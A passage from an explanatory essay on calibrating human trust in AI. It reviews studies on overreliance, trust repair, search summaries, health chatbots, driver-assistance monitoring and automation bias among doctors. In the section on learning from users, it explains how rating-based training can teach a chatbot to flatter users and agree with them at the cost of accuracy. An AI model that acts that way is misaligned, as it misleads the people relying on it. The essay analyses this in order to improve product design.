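After this error, the person will think the AI is 82% likely to be right the next time it states 90%, down from 89%. A correct answer would have raised the estimate only to 92%, because the person already expected the AI to be right.

By the last trial, people with the overconfident AI had an average b of −1.9. This means that when the AI stated 50% confidence, they thought it was 13% likely to be right, compared with about 65% at the start. The formula describes people's judgements roughly, and its predictions matched 75% of them.

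### When outcomes come late or never

Li and Steyvers suggest that if people can learn to recalibrate scores themselves, developers might tolerate more miscalibration. That would be risky for drug doses, because the experiment made learning unusually easy. The scores separated right answers from wrong ones almost perfectly (the settings imply an AUROC above 0.99), whereas GPT-6 Astra's AUROC on satellite images was 0.78. People also saw about 25 errors in 50 trials. A pharmacist using a dosing tool that is right 97% of the time would, on average, see one or two errors in 50 doses and need more than 800 doses to see 25.

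Real outcomes are also harder to interpret. Jones and colleagues point out that the results of financial or dietary advice may appear long afterwards, that a job application can fail for many reasons, and that some historical and interpersonal questions never get a definite answer. A patient may recover despite a wrong dose or get worse despite a right one. If the pharmacist changes the dose, nobody learns what effect the original would have had.

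In Jones and colleagues' study, participants could tell a reliable chatbot from an unreliable one only when they learned the correct answers. Even then, people may learn only whether to trust an AI in general. After giving four correct answers, each confirmed by feedback, a chatbot argued for a false answer to some participants and persuaded 96% of them. Only 24 people were in this group, and they had felt unsure about the questions, but the result shows how a good record can produce overreliance. Someone who has seen the tool give 50 correct doses has little reason to doubt the next one.

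One pharmacist may see too few errors to learn from, but a hospital can partly make up for this by pooling outcomes. A message such as "Of the last 400 doses scored above 95%, reviewers found 12 wrong" lets every pharmacist learn from all 400 cases. A breakdown by age group or drug would show where the errors occur.

### Before the first real decision

Designers can also try to set expectations before people start. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* tested this with 418 members of the British public, who judged an AI's assessments of 15 skin lesions. Each assessment came with a melanoma score, a reliability score and a map of the areas that had influenced the AI. Beforehand, one group saw no example assessments, and three others saw confident ones, unconfident ones, or one of each. A fifth group saw one of each and learned that rotating, blurring or brightening a photograph could greatly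 change the AI's assessment of the same lesion.

Only the warning about altered photographs made a difference compared with no examples, and it affected people's ratings of individual assessments but not their overall trust in the system. Which 15 lesions people happened to see accounted for about 31% of the variation in how well their case-by-case trust matched the AI's performance, while the introduction accounted for about 3%.

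*Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* reports no evidence that calibration improved with experience. But participants never saw the true diagnoses, so they had no direct way to learn which assessments were wrong. The statistical models of how calibration changed over time also did not give reliable estimates, so the study provides little evidence about what people would learn if they saw outcomes.

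A warning is more useful if it makes clear when people should act differently. A nurse who reads "This tool is often wrong for infants, so calculate those doses yourself" knows which doses to check, whereas "This tool can make mistakes" applies equally to every dose.

People also need to judge their own ability, since someone who overrates it will reject good advice. In *Are You Really Sure?*, Ma, Shi and colleagues (2024) tested three ways to calibrate self-confidence by asking 241 people to predict strangers' incomes without AI. Some thought of reasons they might be wrong, some bet coins on their answers, and some first did 20 practice cases that revealed the correct answers and showed whether they had been overconfident or underconfident. Thinking of reasons and practising with feedback both improved calibration, but people found the first more demanding. People who got no help were the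 worst calibrated, yet they rated their own confidence as more appropriate than people in those two groups did.

The researchers then gave 117 other people an AI that was right 75% of the time and displayed its confidence. Those who had practised with feedback showed less underreliance and made more accurate final decisions, but their overreliance was not significantly lower. When they disagreed with the AI, they more often chose the more confident answer, whether their own or the AI's. This helped when the AI's confidence was a good indication of whether it was right, but led to more errors when the AI was wrong but confident, or right but unsure.

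The practice may have helped mainly by making people better at the task. Before they saw the AI's answers, their own were already 78% right on average. When they and the AI disagreed at first, their final accuracy was not significantly better than that of people without the practice. For a hospital, 20 practice doses with known answers might still be worthwhile, as long as some include confident errors by the tool.

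### After a visible error

The opposite problem can arise when people do see an AI make mistakes. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports five studies in which 2,367 people forecast either how well business students had done or how American states ranked by number of airline passengers. People then chose whether their bonus would depend on a statistical model's forecasts or a person's (usually their own). In four of the studies, some had first seen how accurate the model was, some how accurate the person was, some both, and some neither.

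The model was more accurate in every study. People's errors were 15% to 29% larger than the model's in the tasks about students and 90% to 97% larger in the tasks about states. But people who had seen the model's results were less likely to choose it. Those who had seen both the model's and a person's results were among the least likely to choose the model, even though 83% of them had watched it do better. Seeing the model's errors lowered confidence in the model in all four studies, while seeing a person's errors significantly lowered confidence in that person in only one.

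It may have been reasonable for people to lose some confidence in the model after seeing its results, because they might have expected it to be better than it was. They were then about equally confident in the model and the person, but most made the mistake of betting on the person, who was the worse forecaster. Dietvorst and colleagues later found that people are more willing to use a model when they can adjust its forecasts.

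Newer experiments suggest that people don't always abandon an AI after a few errors. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 people ten attempts by an AI to draw a diagram, of which one, three or five failed. People then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves and earn 50 cents if it succeeded. Average bids were 27, 24 and 21 cents, respectively.

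If the tool kept succeeding at the rate people had seen, a chance to use it would be worth 45, 35 or 25 cents, depending on the version. Bids fell by only 6 cents between the best and worst versions, although the value fell by 20. People seem to have undervalued the good tool more than the bad one, but they had to write their own instructions for it and may have doubted that they could write good ones. The researchers also expected failures on easy diagrams to lower bids more than failures on hard ones, but the bids (23 and 25 cents) did not differ significantly. Everyone saw at least one failure, so the experiment can't show the effect of a first failure.

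In Jones and colleagues' experiments, trust in chatbots tended to start high and fall only when people learned of errors. A chatbot with a mixed record still persuaded people 55% of the time, compared with 45% for a person with the same record, so people showed no sign of judging the chatbot more harshly. Unlike the statistical models in Dietvorst and colleagues' studies, which only give a number, a chatbot can give arguments for its answers. *The guarded engagement loop* suggests that people can also respond to an error by changing how they use a chatbot instead of giving it up.

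### When regained trust is deserved

Companies often want to win back trust after an error, and an apology or explanation can do that without improving the next output. In *Trust Formation, Error Impact, and Repair in Human–AI Financial Advisory* (Han and Ko, 2025), 294 people received three rounds of financial advice. A single error reduced trust substantially, and an explanation afterwards helped restore it, in some cases above its original level. People who knew more about finance lost more trust after the error and regained more after the explanation.

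The way a chatbot addresses users can also protect trust. Mou, Ye and Ma (2026), in *Building and Repairing Trust in Chatbots*, had 132 students invest virtual coins over seven rounds with advice from a researcher who posed as a chatbot and followed a script. The "chatbot" addressed some students as a friend and others as a master. Everyone lost money in rounds four and six, whatever the advice had been. Students with the friendly chatbot kept their investments steadier after the losses, although it had performed no better.

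Much of the other evidence comes from studies of robots. *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)* (2026) reports earlier findings that specific explanations restored trust better than general admissions of failure, and that a broken promise to improve did more harm than no response. Robots that corrected their own mistakes without asking also regained more trust than those that waited for permission. Apologies, explanations and promises lose their effect as failures accumulate, according to *WSM-Aware HRI* (2026).

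*When Robots Say No* (2025) describes an experiment in which the explanation that restored the most trust blamed something outside the robot. Such an explanation should reassure people only if it is true. If a dosing tool suggests the wrong dose because a hospital's records listed the wrong weight for a child, the tool may be as reliable as before. But if the tool misread a correct record, blaming the record would lead people to trust the tool more than they should.

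*Who's Sorry Now* (2025) found that chatbot users broadly prefer apologies that explain the error, but they disagree about what kind suits a hallucination. Preferring an apology is not evidence that people will judge the next answer more accurately.

Users are right to regain trust in an AI if it has improved, or if they had overreacted to an error consistent with its usual error rate. A pharmacist who sees one wrong dose from a tool that is right 97% of the time has learned almost nothing about it, and should go back to trusting it about as much as before. A team that claims to have fixed a fault in an AI needs to show results on new cases of the kind it got wrong.

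A few correct answers after an error are weak evidence that a tool is now reliable. Five correct infant doses in a row might reassure a nurse, but they show with 95% confidence only that the tool is right at least 55% of the time. Twenty in a row raise that figure to 86%, and about 100 raise it to 97%. A useful message after an error would therefore give the cause, the fix and the test results: "The tool used the rule for severe infections. We corrected this on 3 May, and it has since been right on all 100 test cases with mild infections." Until such results exist, the product should keep prompting users to check that kind of dose.

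### What the AI learns from its users

Developers can train a model to produce more of the answers that users rate highly, or to imitate the changes users make. Ratings are easy to collect, but they measure what people liked, and people often can't tell whether an answer is right. In Jones and colleagues' second experiment, where nobody learned the correct answers, people rated the always-right chatbot 4.5 out of 7 for reliability and the always-wrong one 3.9, not a significant difference. Across the experiments, flattery was the tactic most strongly associated with persuasion. If users also reward flattery with a thumbs-up, a model trained on their ratings will learn to flatter.

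User ratings can favor a chatbot that agrees with users over one that is accurate. In an invented example, users state their view in 100 questions and are right in 60. One version of a chatbot always gives the right answer, so it contradicts the user 40 times. Another always agrees with the user, so it is wrong 40 times. If users give a thumbs-up to 80% of the answers that agree with them and 50% of those that don't, the accurate version gets 68 thumbs-up and the agreeable one gets 80. A team choosing by ratings would pick the version that is wrong 40% of the time. Its users would then see fewer of the disagreements that might have made them check.

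Corrections are more informative than ratings, but they can be wrong too. The pharmacist in the earlier example catches 24 of the 30 wrong doses in every 1,000. If the pharmacist also replaces 1% of the right doses with wrong ones, about 10 of the 34 corrections would train the tool on an error. If the pharmacist replaces 5%, two thirds of the corrections would. And if the developers treat every accepted dose as right, overreliance would make the training data worse as well as the decisions, because the six errors that the pharmacist missed would become examples to imitate.

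A good request for feedback asks about something the user is in a position to know. The right amount of effort also depends on the risk:

| | Low risk, such as a song | High risk, such as a drug dose |
|---|---|---|
| When to ask | Rarely, since skips and replays already show what the listener likes | When someone changes the dose, and again when the outcome is known |
| What to ask | "Wrong mood, or heard it too often?" | "What was wrong: the weight, the rule or the calculation?" |
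| Who checks the answer | Nobody | An expert, before it enters the training data |
| What else to collect | Reactions to a few songs outside the listener's usual taste | A random sample of accepted doses, to find errors that nobody reported |

A listener's reaction to a song is close to the right answer, so learning from it directly does little harm. Asking a nurse whether a dose was "helpful" would be nearly useless, because the nurse may find a wrong dose helpful until the patient gets worse.

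The product should also show users what happened to their correction. A pharmacist who changes 240 mg to 120 mg may assume that the tool won't repeat the mistake, and so check the next dose less carefully. If the correction is still waiting for review, the screen could show "The tool has not changed yet. Keep checking doses for mild infections."

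## Products used by the public

A pharmacist has training, work time set aside for checking, and a dosing rule to check against. Someone who asks a search engine which car to buy or a chatbot about a headache often has none of these. They also use the product to save time, and checking its answer uses up some of the time saved.

### Songs, photos and fares

When a mistake is harmless and easy to see, such as a bad song or a clumsy photo edit, undoing it usually takes less effort than confirming every result. If a photo tool removes strangers from the background of holiday pictures, the user can judge the result by looking at it, so an explanation of which parts of the picture influenced the edit would only add reading time.

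The same tool is riskier if someone uses it to sharpen a blurred photo of a medicine label. It may fill in a wrong digit and turn 3 mg into 8 mg. The picture looks better, so the user has no reason to press "Undo". It would help to show the original next to the edited version and mark the parts the tool filled in.

Forecasts are harder because nobody can check them in advance. Suppose an app advises a traveller to wait before booking a $300 flight. If the forecast is right, the fare will fall by $40, and if it is wrong, the fare will rise by $100. Waiting saves money on average only if p, the probability that the forecast is right, satisfies 40p > 100(1 − p), so p must be above about 71%. A traveller who reads "Prices are likely to fall" can't tell whether the probability is that high, so the app should show the probability and both amounts. The company could also refund the fare increase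 when the forecast is wrong, which would remove most of the traveller's risk and make overconfident forecasts expensive for the company.

A navigation app could tell someone driving to the airport that the trip usually takes 40 minutes but takes 65 on one day in ten.

### Search engines that answer the question

Many search engines now write an answer as well as listing pages. In *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice*, Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2023) tested how this affects decisions. They asked 90 people to choose, from each of five pairs of SUVs, the one with more cargo space for its length. Some used an ordinary search engine and others used a tool built on GPT-3.5. The last pair included a Toyota whose cargo space the model tended to get wrong, because it gave the figure with the back seats up instead of folded down.

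| | Ordinary search | Search with a language model |
|---|---|---|
| Time per decision | 3.4 minutes | 1.6 minutes |
| Right choice, first four pairs | 92% | 95% |
| Right choice, last pair | 93% | 47% |
| Rating of the experience (1 to 5) | 3.10 | 4.41 |

For the last pair of cars, 30 of the 51 people with the language model asked it only one question. Of those 30, 23 got a wrong answer and chose the wrong car. Nobody who got a wrong figure looked up the measurement again, even though the figure was oddly small for a large SUV. People rated the two tools as about equally reliable.

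In a second experiment, 120 people used a tool built on GPT-3, and some saw colour-coded measurements in its answers. Red marked numbers the model had given a probability of 50% or less, and in one version green marked the rest. On the pair the model tended to get wrong, 26% of people chose correctly without colours, 53% with red only, and 58% with red and green. The colours made little difference on the easy pairs, where accuracy was already high.

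The red marks worked by making people search again. Among people with the colours who had put the whole comparison into their first question, 15 of 31 asked a useful follow-up question when the answer contained doubtful numbers, compared with 5 of 24 on the previous pair. Among those without the colours, 2 of 19 did so on each pair.

This is a much better result than in Villavicencio and colleagues' experiment, where red shading made people agree with the AI more. Spatharioti and colleagues shaded only the numbers that determined the answer, and they arranged the task so that errors usually had low confidence. They had given the model the correct measurements for every question after the first, so searching again fixed the mistake. In a real product, searching again might repeat the error. Even under these conditions, more than 40% of people who saw coloured answers chose the wrong car.

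Google's AI Overviews, the summaries at the top of its search results, show sources for users to check instead of using colours. In spring 2025, the desktop page showed up to three sources to the right of the summary and a "Show all" button. On a phone, readers might see no sources until they tapped "Show more".

Few people open the source links. In *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026) analysed the web browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025 and found that about 18% of their searches produced an AI Overview.

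| What people did next | Page with an AI Overview | Page without one |
|---|---|---|
| Opened a source cited in the summary | 1% | not applicable |
| Opened an ordinary search result | 8% | 15% |
| Ended the browsing session | 26% | 16% |

The differences remained after the researchers controlled for the length and form of the question, but the study is observational, so the summaries may not have caused them. It also doesn't show how often people accepted something false. Someone casually wondering about the height of a mountain has little reason to open a source, and some people who opened an ordinary result may have been checking the summary. But the summaries also cover serious subjects. Chapekis and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Hu and colleagues in which summaries appeared on 84% of searches about baby care and pregnancy, gave inconsistent information and often lacked medical warnings.

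People may also ignore the summaries. *AI Overviews in Academic Search* (Frommholz, 2026) tested summaries in a social science search engine with 30 participants, who rarely expanded them. They opened slightly fewer results, but the sample is too small to conclude more.

### Does "can make mistakes" change anything?

ChatGPT shows every user the same warning, "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info.", whatever they ask and however likely the answer is to be right. Users have to decide for themselves what is important and which answers are doubtful. As with approval prompts for agents, a warning that appeared only on the more doubtful answers would help users focus their limited checking time on the answers most likely to contain errors.

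*'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail* (Kiyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu, 2026) tested the general warning on 186 medical students. The students diagnosed three patients and then read an argument for a different diagnosis, which the researchers attributed to ChatGPT. They changed their minds in 15.9% of cases with the warning and 15.3% without it. But each case fitted both diagnoses, so the trial measured how often students followed the AI, not whether they accepted wrong advice. They also followed it so rarely that a warning could hardly have reduced this. Members of the public who trust a chatbot more might react differently.

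Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, came closer to comparing a general warning with one tied to a particular answer. They gave 400 people two logic questions from the LSAT and two photographs of jars in which to estimate the number of beans or sweets. GPT-4o's advice came either plain, with a fixed reminder to verify it, or with uncertain words highlighted. (A fourth group had to work out the answer from hints.)

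On the logic questions, the fixed reminder was the only method that significantly improved people's ability to follow good advice and reject bad advice. Highlighting made them reject more bad advice, but they also tended to reject more good advice. On the jar task, neither method improved appropriate reliance, and neither significantly changed accuracy on either task. People answered only four questions each, so the experiment can't show whether they would learn to ignore the reminder after seeing it hundreds of times, as Bo and colleagues expect.

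Moving the warning or making it bolder may not help much. In *The Transparency Trap*, Todkar (2026) showed 52 people short passages of advice with a disclaimer at the top, at the end or not at all. Placement had no significant effect on how much people said the disclaimer influenced them. This is weak evidence, because people who saw no disclaimer still rated its influence at 3.12 out of 5, almost as high as those who saw one. One participant said the disclaimer gave them more confidence in the information because it made the AI seem aware of its limits.

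*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026), a review of research on AI advisers, concludes that general warnings have the weakest and most mixed effects of the methods it examined. It considers descriptions of where a system tends to fail more promising. In a study by Cabrera and colleagues, such descriptions improved error detection on three kinds of task. A company could provide them without a confidence score for each answer. For example, a chatbot that often misreads tables could show a warning whenever a user uploads one.

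### Asking a chatbot about symptoms

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, gave 1,298 people in the UK written descriptions of medical problems. They asked participants to decide whether to stay at home, see a doctor or call an ambulance, and to list the conditions that might explain the symptoms. Some used one of three language models, and the rest used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly web searches.

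The table shows how often a relevant condition came up at each stage.

| | Model alone, given the full description | Model, in conversation with a person | Person's final answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | under 34.5% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | under 34.5% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | under 34.5% |

People without a chatbot had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition compared with people who had one. All groups were about equally poor at choosing what to do, with 43% right overall. Even with all the facts, the models alone chose correctly between 49% and 65% of the time, so they were far from reliable advisers on this question.

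Much of the loss happened because people left out symptoms. In 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the first message gave only part of the relevant information. People also failed to pick out the right suggestions. The models suggested 2.21 conditions per conversation on average, of which 34% were correct. On people's final lists, 39% of the conditions were correct, which is little better than if people had chosen from the models' suggestions at random.

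A confidence score would not have solved the problem of users leaving out details, because a model can't account for missing details unless it prompts for them. The models were also inconsistent. When two people described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, one was correctly told to seek emergency care and the other was told to lie down in a dark room. Neither could have known that a small change in wording would produce the opposite advice.

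These models are old, and in The Star's *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026), an OpenAI spokesperson cited internal data and said that current models are significantly better at health questions. But more recent tests also found serious errors. According to *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026), Ramaswamy and colleagues found that ChatGPT Health advised waiting 24 to 48 hours in more than half of the emergencies they tested. In borderline cases, its advice also changed, mostly towards less urgent care, if the user said family or friends had played down the symptoms.

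*How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (2026) examined 15,555 real health conversations from four countries, including India and Nigeria. It classed 33% to 48% of conversations about symptoms and care as high-risk, compared with 8% to 12% of those seeking general health information. In each country, more than half of users received at least one high-risk answer. The rate rose with each generation from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.1, then fell with GPT-5.2 only in India and Nigeria. The rise suggests that better test scores alone don't make a chatbot safer to use, though it doesn't prove that the models got worse, since people may have asked newer ones more serious questions.

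A product can ask for the missing information. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026) describes a trial that Google's health app offered to 5,960 American adults. It compared a plain chatbot with two versions of a tool that helps people prepare for a doctor's appointment step by step. Doctors rated the tool's conversations as more comprehensive and better suited to the patient than the chatbot's, and about as safe. The tool's users more often reported feeling prepared, but they answered immediately after the conversation, so the trial can't show whether their appointments went better. The tool also lowers the risk of a bad decision, because a doctor sees the patient before anyone acts on the advice.

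Apple began a larger study in November 2026. Quasim's *Can AI answer your health questions?* (2026) reports that the study will enrol up to 200,000 American adults, and AppleInsider's *New Apple health study wants to find out how much you trust AI* (2026) reports that it will run for a year. To learn whether people's trust is well calibrated, Apple would need to record which answers were wrong and what people did about them, as well as how much they trusted the app.

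### Cars that need watching

Driver-assistance systems can steer and control speed on motorways, but the driver has to watch the road and take over when the system fails. Staying attentive becomes harder as the system gets more reliable. Suppose a system misses a stopped vehicle once in 1,000 hours. Someone who uses it for an hour a day will drive for almost three years, on average, before this happens, and will learn in the meantime that looking away does no harm.

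Suppose a car's partial automation system fails once every 1,000 hours. If the driver looks away 2% of the time and otherwise always brakes in time, one failure in 50 causes a crash, or one crash every 50,000 hours. If engineers make the system ten times as reliable, but the driver relaxes and looks away 20% of the time, there is still one crash every 50,000 hours. The real numbers are unknown, but the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety in the US (IIHS, 2024) found little evidence in crash records and insurance data that these systems prevent crashes.

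Drivers pay less attention as they get used to partial automation. In IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation*, people who drove with Volvo's Pilot Assist were more than twice as likely to show signs of disengagement after a month as at the start. By then, they were also over 12 times likelier to let go of the wheel completely than when they drove without the system.

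Many systems therefore monitor the driver and give a warning if they seem inattentive. This works only if the monitor measures attention. IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024) reports that drivers using Pilot Assist were much more likely to check their phones or eat, and that some did so while obeying the reminders. If nudging the steering wheel every few seconds prevents the warning, drivers learn to do that. Cars.com's *Most Automaker Partial Automation Driving Systems Need Improvements* reports that IIHS rated the safeguards of 14 systems and found none good, one acceptable, two marginal and 11 poor. In IIHS's *First partial driving automation safeguard ratings show industry has work to do*, its president pointed out that at least one system did well in each category, so the industry already knows how to fix the problems.

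The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates transport accidents in the US, examined two crashes in 2024 that killed three people. In both, a Ford Mustang Mach-E in partial automation mode hit a stationary vehicle at highway speed, and neither the driver nor the system braked. The board found that overreliance on Ford's BlueCruise system contributed to both crashes. The system's monitoring had failed to detect glances away from the road, according to CNN (2026).

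The Philadelphia crash had causes besides overreliance. The driver was drunk, probably using a phone, and travelling about 27 mph over the limit in a work zone. But the NTSB also blamed Ford for a design that permitted such speeds. A speed limit in the software protects people even when the driver ignores every warning. In its final report, the NTSB (2026) also criticised the lack of federal requirements for recording crash data, without which manufacturers may not learn that their systems were involved.

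Giving drivers more control may keep them engaged. Some partial automation systems stay on when the driver adjusts the steering, while others switch off. IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* reports that people whose cars allowed shared steering were 40% to 48% less likely to say they would keep their hands off the wheel. These were stated intentions, and people who choose such cars may differ from other drivers.

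Product names could also affect what drivers expect. "Autopilot" and "Super Cruise" may suggest that the car can drive itself, while "Pilot Assist" suggests that it only helps. But drivers also become less attentive with Pilot Assist, so cars with modestly named systems still need to monitor drivers' attention well.

### When signs of reliability mislead

Companies earn more when people use their products more often, so they may prefer to increase trust whether or not the products deserve it. User ratings can encourage this. People in the SUV experiment much preferred the tool that led half of them to the wrong car, and Kim and colleagues found that hedged medical answers made people want to use an AI less. Google also has little financial reason to send readers to the sources of its summaries. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) found that at least half of the cited pages carry display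 advertising, which earns nothing if nobody visits, while Google's own ads still appear on the results page.

Calibration doesn't always make a product less popular, though. The red marks on doubtful numbers did not significantly lower people's ratings of the search tool. IIHS's *Consumers want safeguards with partial automation* (2022) found in a survey of more than 1,000 drivers that they preferred systems with safeguards, although carmakers often assume drivers want as much technology as possible.

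Marketing can undo the effect of a warning. Blanchard and colleagues note that companies that display disclaimers often also advertise their systems as reliable. In one of their examples, the US Federal Trade Commission imposed a $193,000 penalty on DoNotPay for marketing a chatbot, without evidence, as equivalent to a human lawyer.

Other cues are harder to regulate. A friendly greeting is not evidence of accuracy, but *Rel-A.I* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) found that features that convey warmth or competence, such as greetings, affect how much people rely on a language model. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) found no significant effect of a chatbot's warmth on whether people reached the right answer when its first answer was wrong. In those cases, people who trusted the chatbot more were less likely to reach the right answer, and people who knew more about chatbots were more likely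 to.

A useful cue can lose its value once developers add it to every answer. Suppose a chatbot is right 90% of the time, and cites a source for 90% of its right answers but only 30% of its wrong ones. An answer with a source is then about 96% likely to be right (0.81 ÷ 0.84). If the company trains the chatbot to attach a source to everything, that likelihood falls to 90%, but users who learned to trust cited answers will still treat them as 96% reliable. Few will notice the change if they open sources as rarely as Google's users do.

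A company's promise is harder to fake if the company has to pay when the promise is wrong, as with a refund for a bad fare forecast. Legal liability can have a similar effect. After Air Canada's chatbot gave a customer misleading information, the airline argued that the chatbot was a separate entity and that the correct information was elsewhere on its website. A Canadian tribunal rejected these arguments and held the airline responsible.

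## Professional decisions in medicine, credit and law

Professionals know their field, so they are better able to check AI output than most of the public. They also have stronger reasons to check it, because a doctor or lawyer who accepts a wrong answer may face a lawsuit or a disciplinary hearing. But experienced doctors still follow wrong AI advice in experiments, and lawyers have submitted court filings that cite cases a chatbot invented. Doctors also reject or misuse AI advice that is better than their own judgement.

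### Wrong advice and experienced doctors

Medical researchers usually discuss overreliance as automation bias, the tendency to favour a machine's recommendation even when better evidence contradicts it. For *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate how suspicious 50 mammograms looked, using the standard scale. The radiologists saw suggested ratings that they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave them reason to trust it, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

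| Radiologists' experience | Right when the suggestion was right | Right when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

More experienced radiologists did better, but even the most experienced group got more than half of the ratings wrong when the AI's suggestion was wrong. The table compares ratings made after right and wrong suggestions, so it doesn't show how well the radiologists would have rated the same mammograms without AI. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, cautions that the figures don't apply directly to practice, because the AI was simulated and was wrong unusually often.

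In a smaller experiment, very experienced doctors seemed unaffected by the AI's errors. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025) had nine readers look for aneurysms (bulges in blood vessels) in 20 brain scans, with and without AI. When the AI marked something harmless, the share of scans that inexperienced readers rated as clearly normal fell from 63% to 23%, while the share for very experienced readers stayed at 63%. This is weak evidence that experts are immune, because each group had so few readers.

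Training doctors to use AI doesn't remove the problem either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan, who had all completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half of the doctors, three of the six recommendations contained deliberate errors. According to NEJM Clinician, about 70% of participants consulted the AI.

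Across all six cases, doctors who received some flawed recommendations averaged 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others. The adjusted difference was 14 points. If the sound recommendations worked equally well in both groups, the errors lowered scores by about 28 points on the cases that contained them. Every doctor had taken the course, so the trial can't show whether it helped, but it did not fully protect them from the effect of the errors.

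### A second opinion from other models

A follow-up trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026), tested an aid for such doctors. It gave 72 AI-trained doctors six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained serious errors, inserted deliberately. Half of the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and a rating of each recommendation, with the rating shown as a number and a traffic light. The rating averaged three scores from language models of other families.

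Doctors with these aids scored 7.6 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The traffic light probably helped more than the benchmark figure, since only the traffic light varied between recommendations, but the trial tested them together. The errors may also have been easy for the other models to detect, because the researchers had inserted them and the other models had no particular reason to share them. If several models learned the same outdated treatment from similar texts, all three might give a wrong recommendation a green light.

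### Heatmaps and biased models

Many medical AI systems explain a result with a heatmap of the image. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested whether heatmaps help clinicians notice that a model is biased. In the study, 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in the US judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease had caused each patient's breathing failure.

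Clinicians saw some cases without AI, some with a reasonably accurate model, and some with a deliberately biased one. One biased model predicted pneumonia for patients aged 80 or over, as Malcom and Smith explain in *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. Without AI, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time.

| | Change in accuracy without a heatmap | Change in accuracy with a heatmap |
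|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

Heatmaps recovered about two points of the loss caused by the biased model, which was not a significant improvement. The true benefit could plausibly be as large as seven points, but clinicians would still do worse than without AI.

Some of the heatmaps highlighted irrelevant features, such as the low bone density common in old age. A clinician would have to notice the highlighted bone, work out that the model was using it as a sign of age, and realise that age was a poor reason to diagnose pneumonia. A sentence such as "Pneumonia is likely because the patient is over 80" would be much easier to reject. Jabbour and colleagues did not test written explanations like this, and a biased model may not be able to produce them, because its developers may not know what it has learned.

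Results with other image explanations are also modest. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (2026), a review, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans. AI predictions raised their accuracy from 82.5% to 87.7%, and adding a heatmap raised it to 88.5%, not a significant further gain. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2025) reports a larger gain from explanations tailored to dermatology. Its 76 dermatologists were 2.8 points more accurate with the explanations than with an AI that gave none, though they judged only 16 images.

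*Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025) reviewed 35 studies and concluded that explanations often make a system more acceptable without making decisions more accurate. It found more promise in getting people to verify the output themselves.

### One diagnosis with reasons, or a list of five?

Language models can explain their answers in words, and the format of those explanations matters. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases, each with a short description and at least one scan. A control group had no AI. The others saw GPT-4's output as a single diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with short justifications, or a single diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

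Radiologists who saw the AI's reasoning were 12.2 points more accurate than the control group, 7.2 points more than those who saw only a diagnosis, and 9.7 points more than those who saw a list of diagnoses. The next table compares how often radiologists gave the same diagnosis as the AI. For those who saw a list, only a match with the AI's first choice counts.

| Format | AI right on its own | Agreed when the AI's diagnosis and explanation were right | Agreed when both were wrong |
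|---|---|---|---|
| Single diagnosis | 75% | 90.1% | 30.6% |
| List of five | 65% | 87.7% | 80.0% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 90.8% | 30.4% |

Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped radiologists detect errors. It may have helped compared with the list, but radiologists accepted wrong diagnoses about equally often with the reasoning and with a bare diagnosis, so the table shows no sign that the reasoning itself exposed errors. The figures for wrong diagnoses are based on only four to seven cases per format. Some of the reasoning group's advantage arose because the AI was right more often when it reasoned step by step. The group still did better when the researchers adjusted for this, but not when they looked only at cases where the AI was right in every format or wrong in every format.

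The list of five did surprisingly badly, given that doctors often work from such lists. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that radiologists stopped looking for other diagnoses because the list seemed complete. When an AI is unsure, offering several options is harmless for song recommendations, but a medical product would also need to show that the right answer may be missing.

### The right form of advice for the decision

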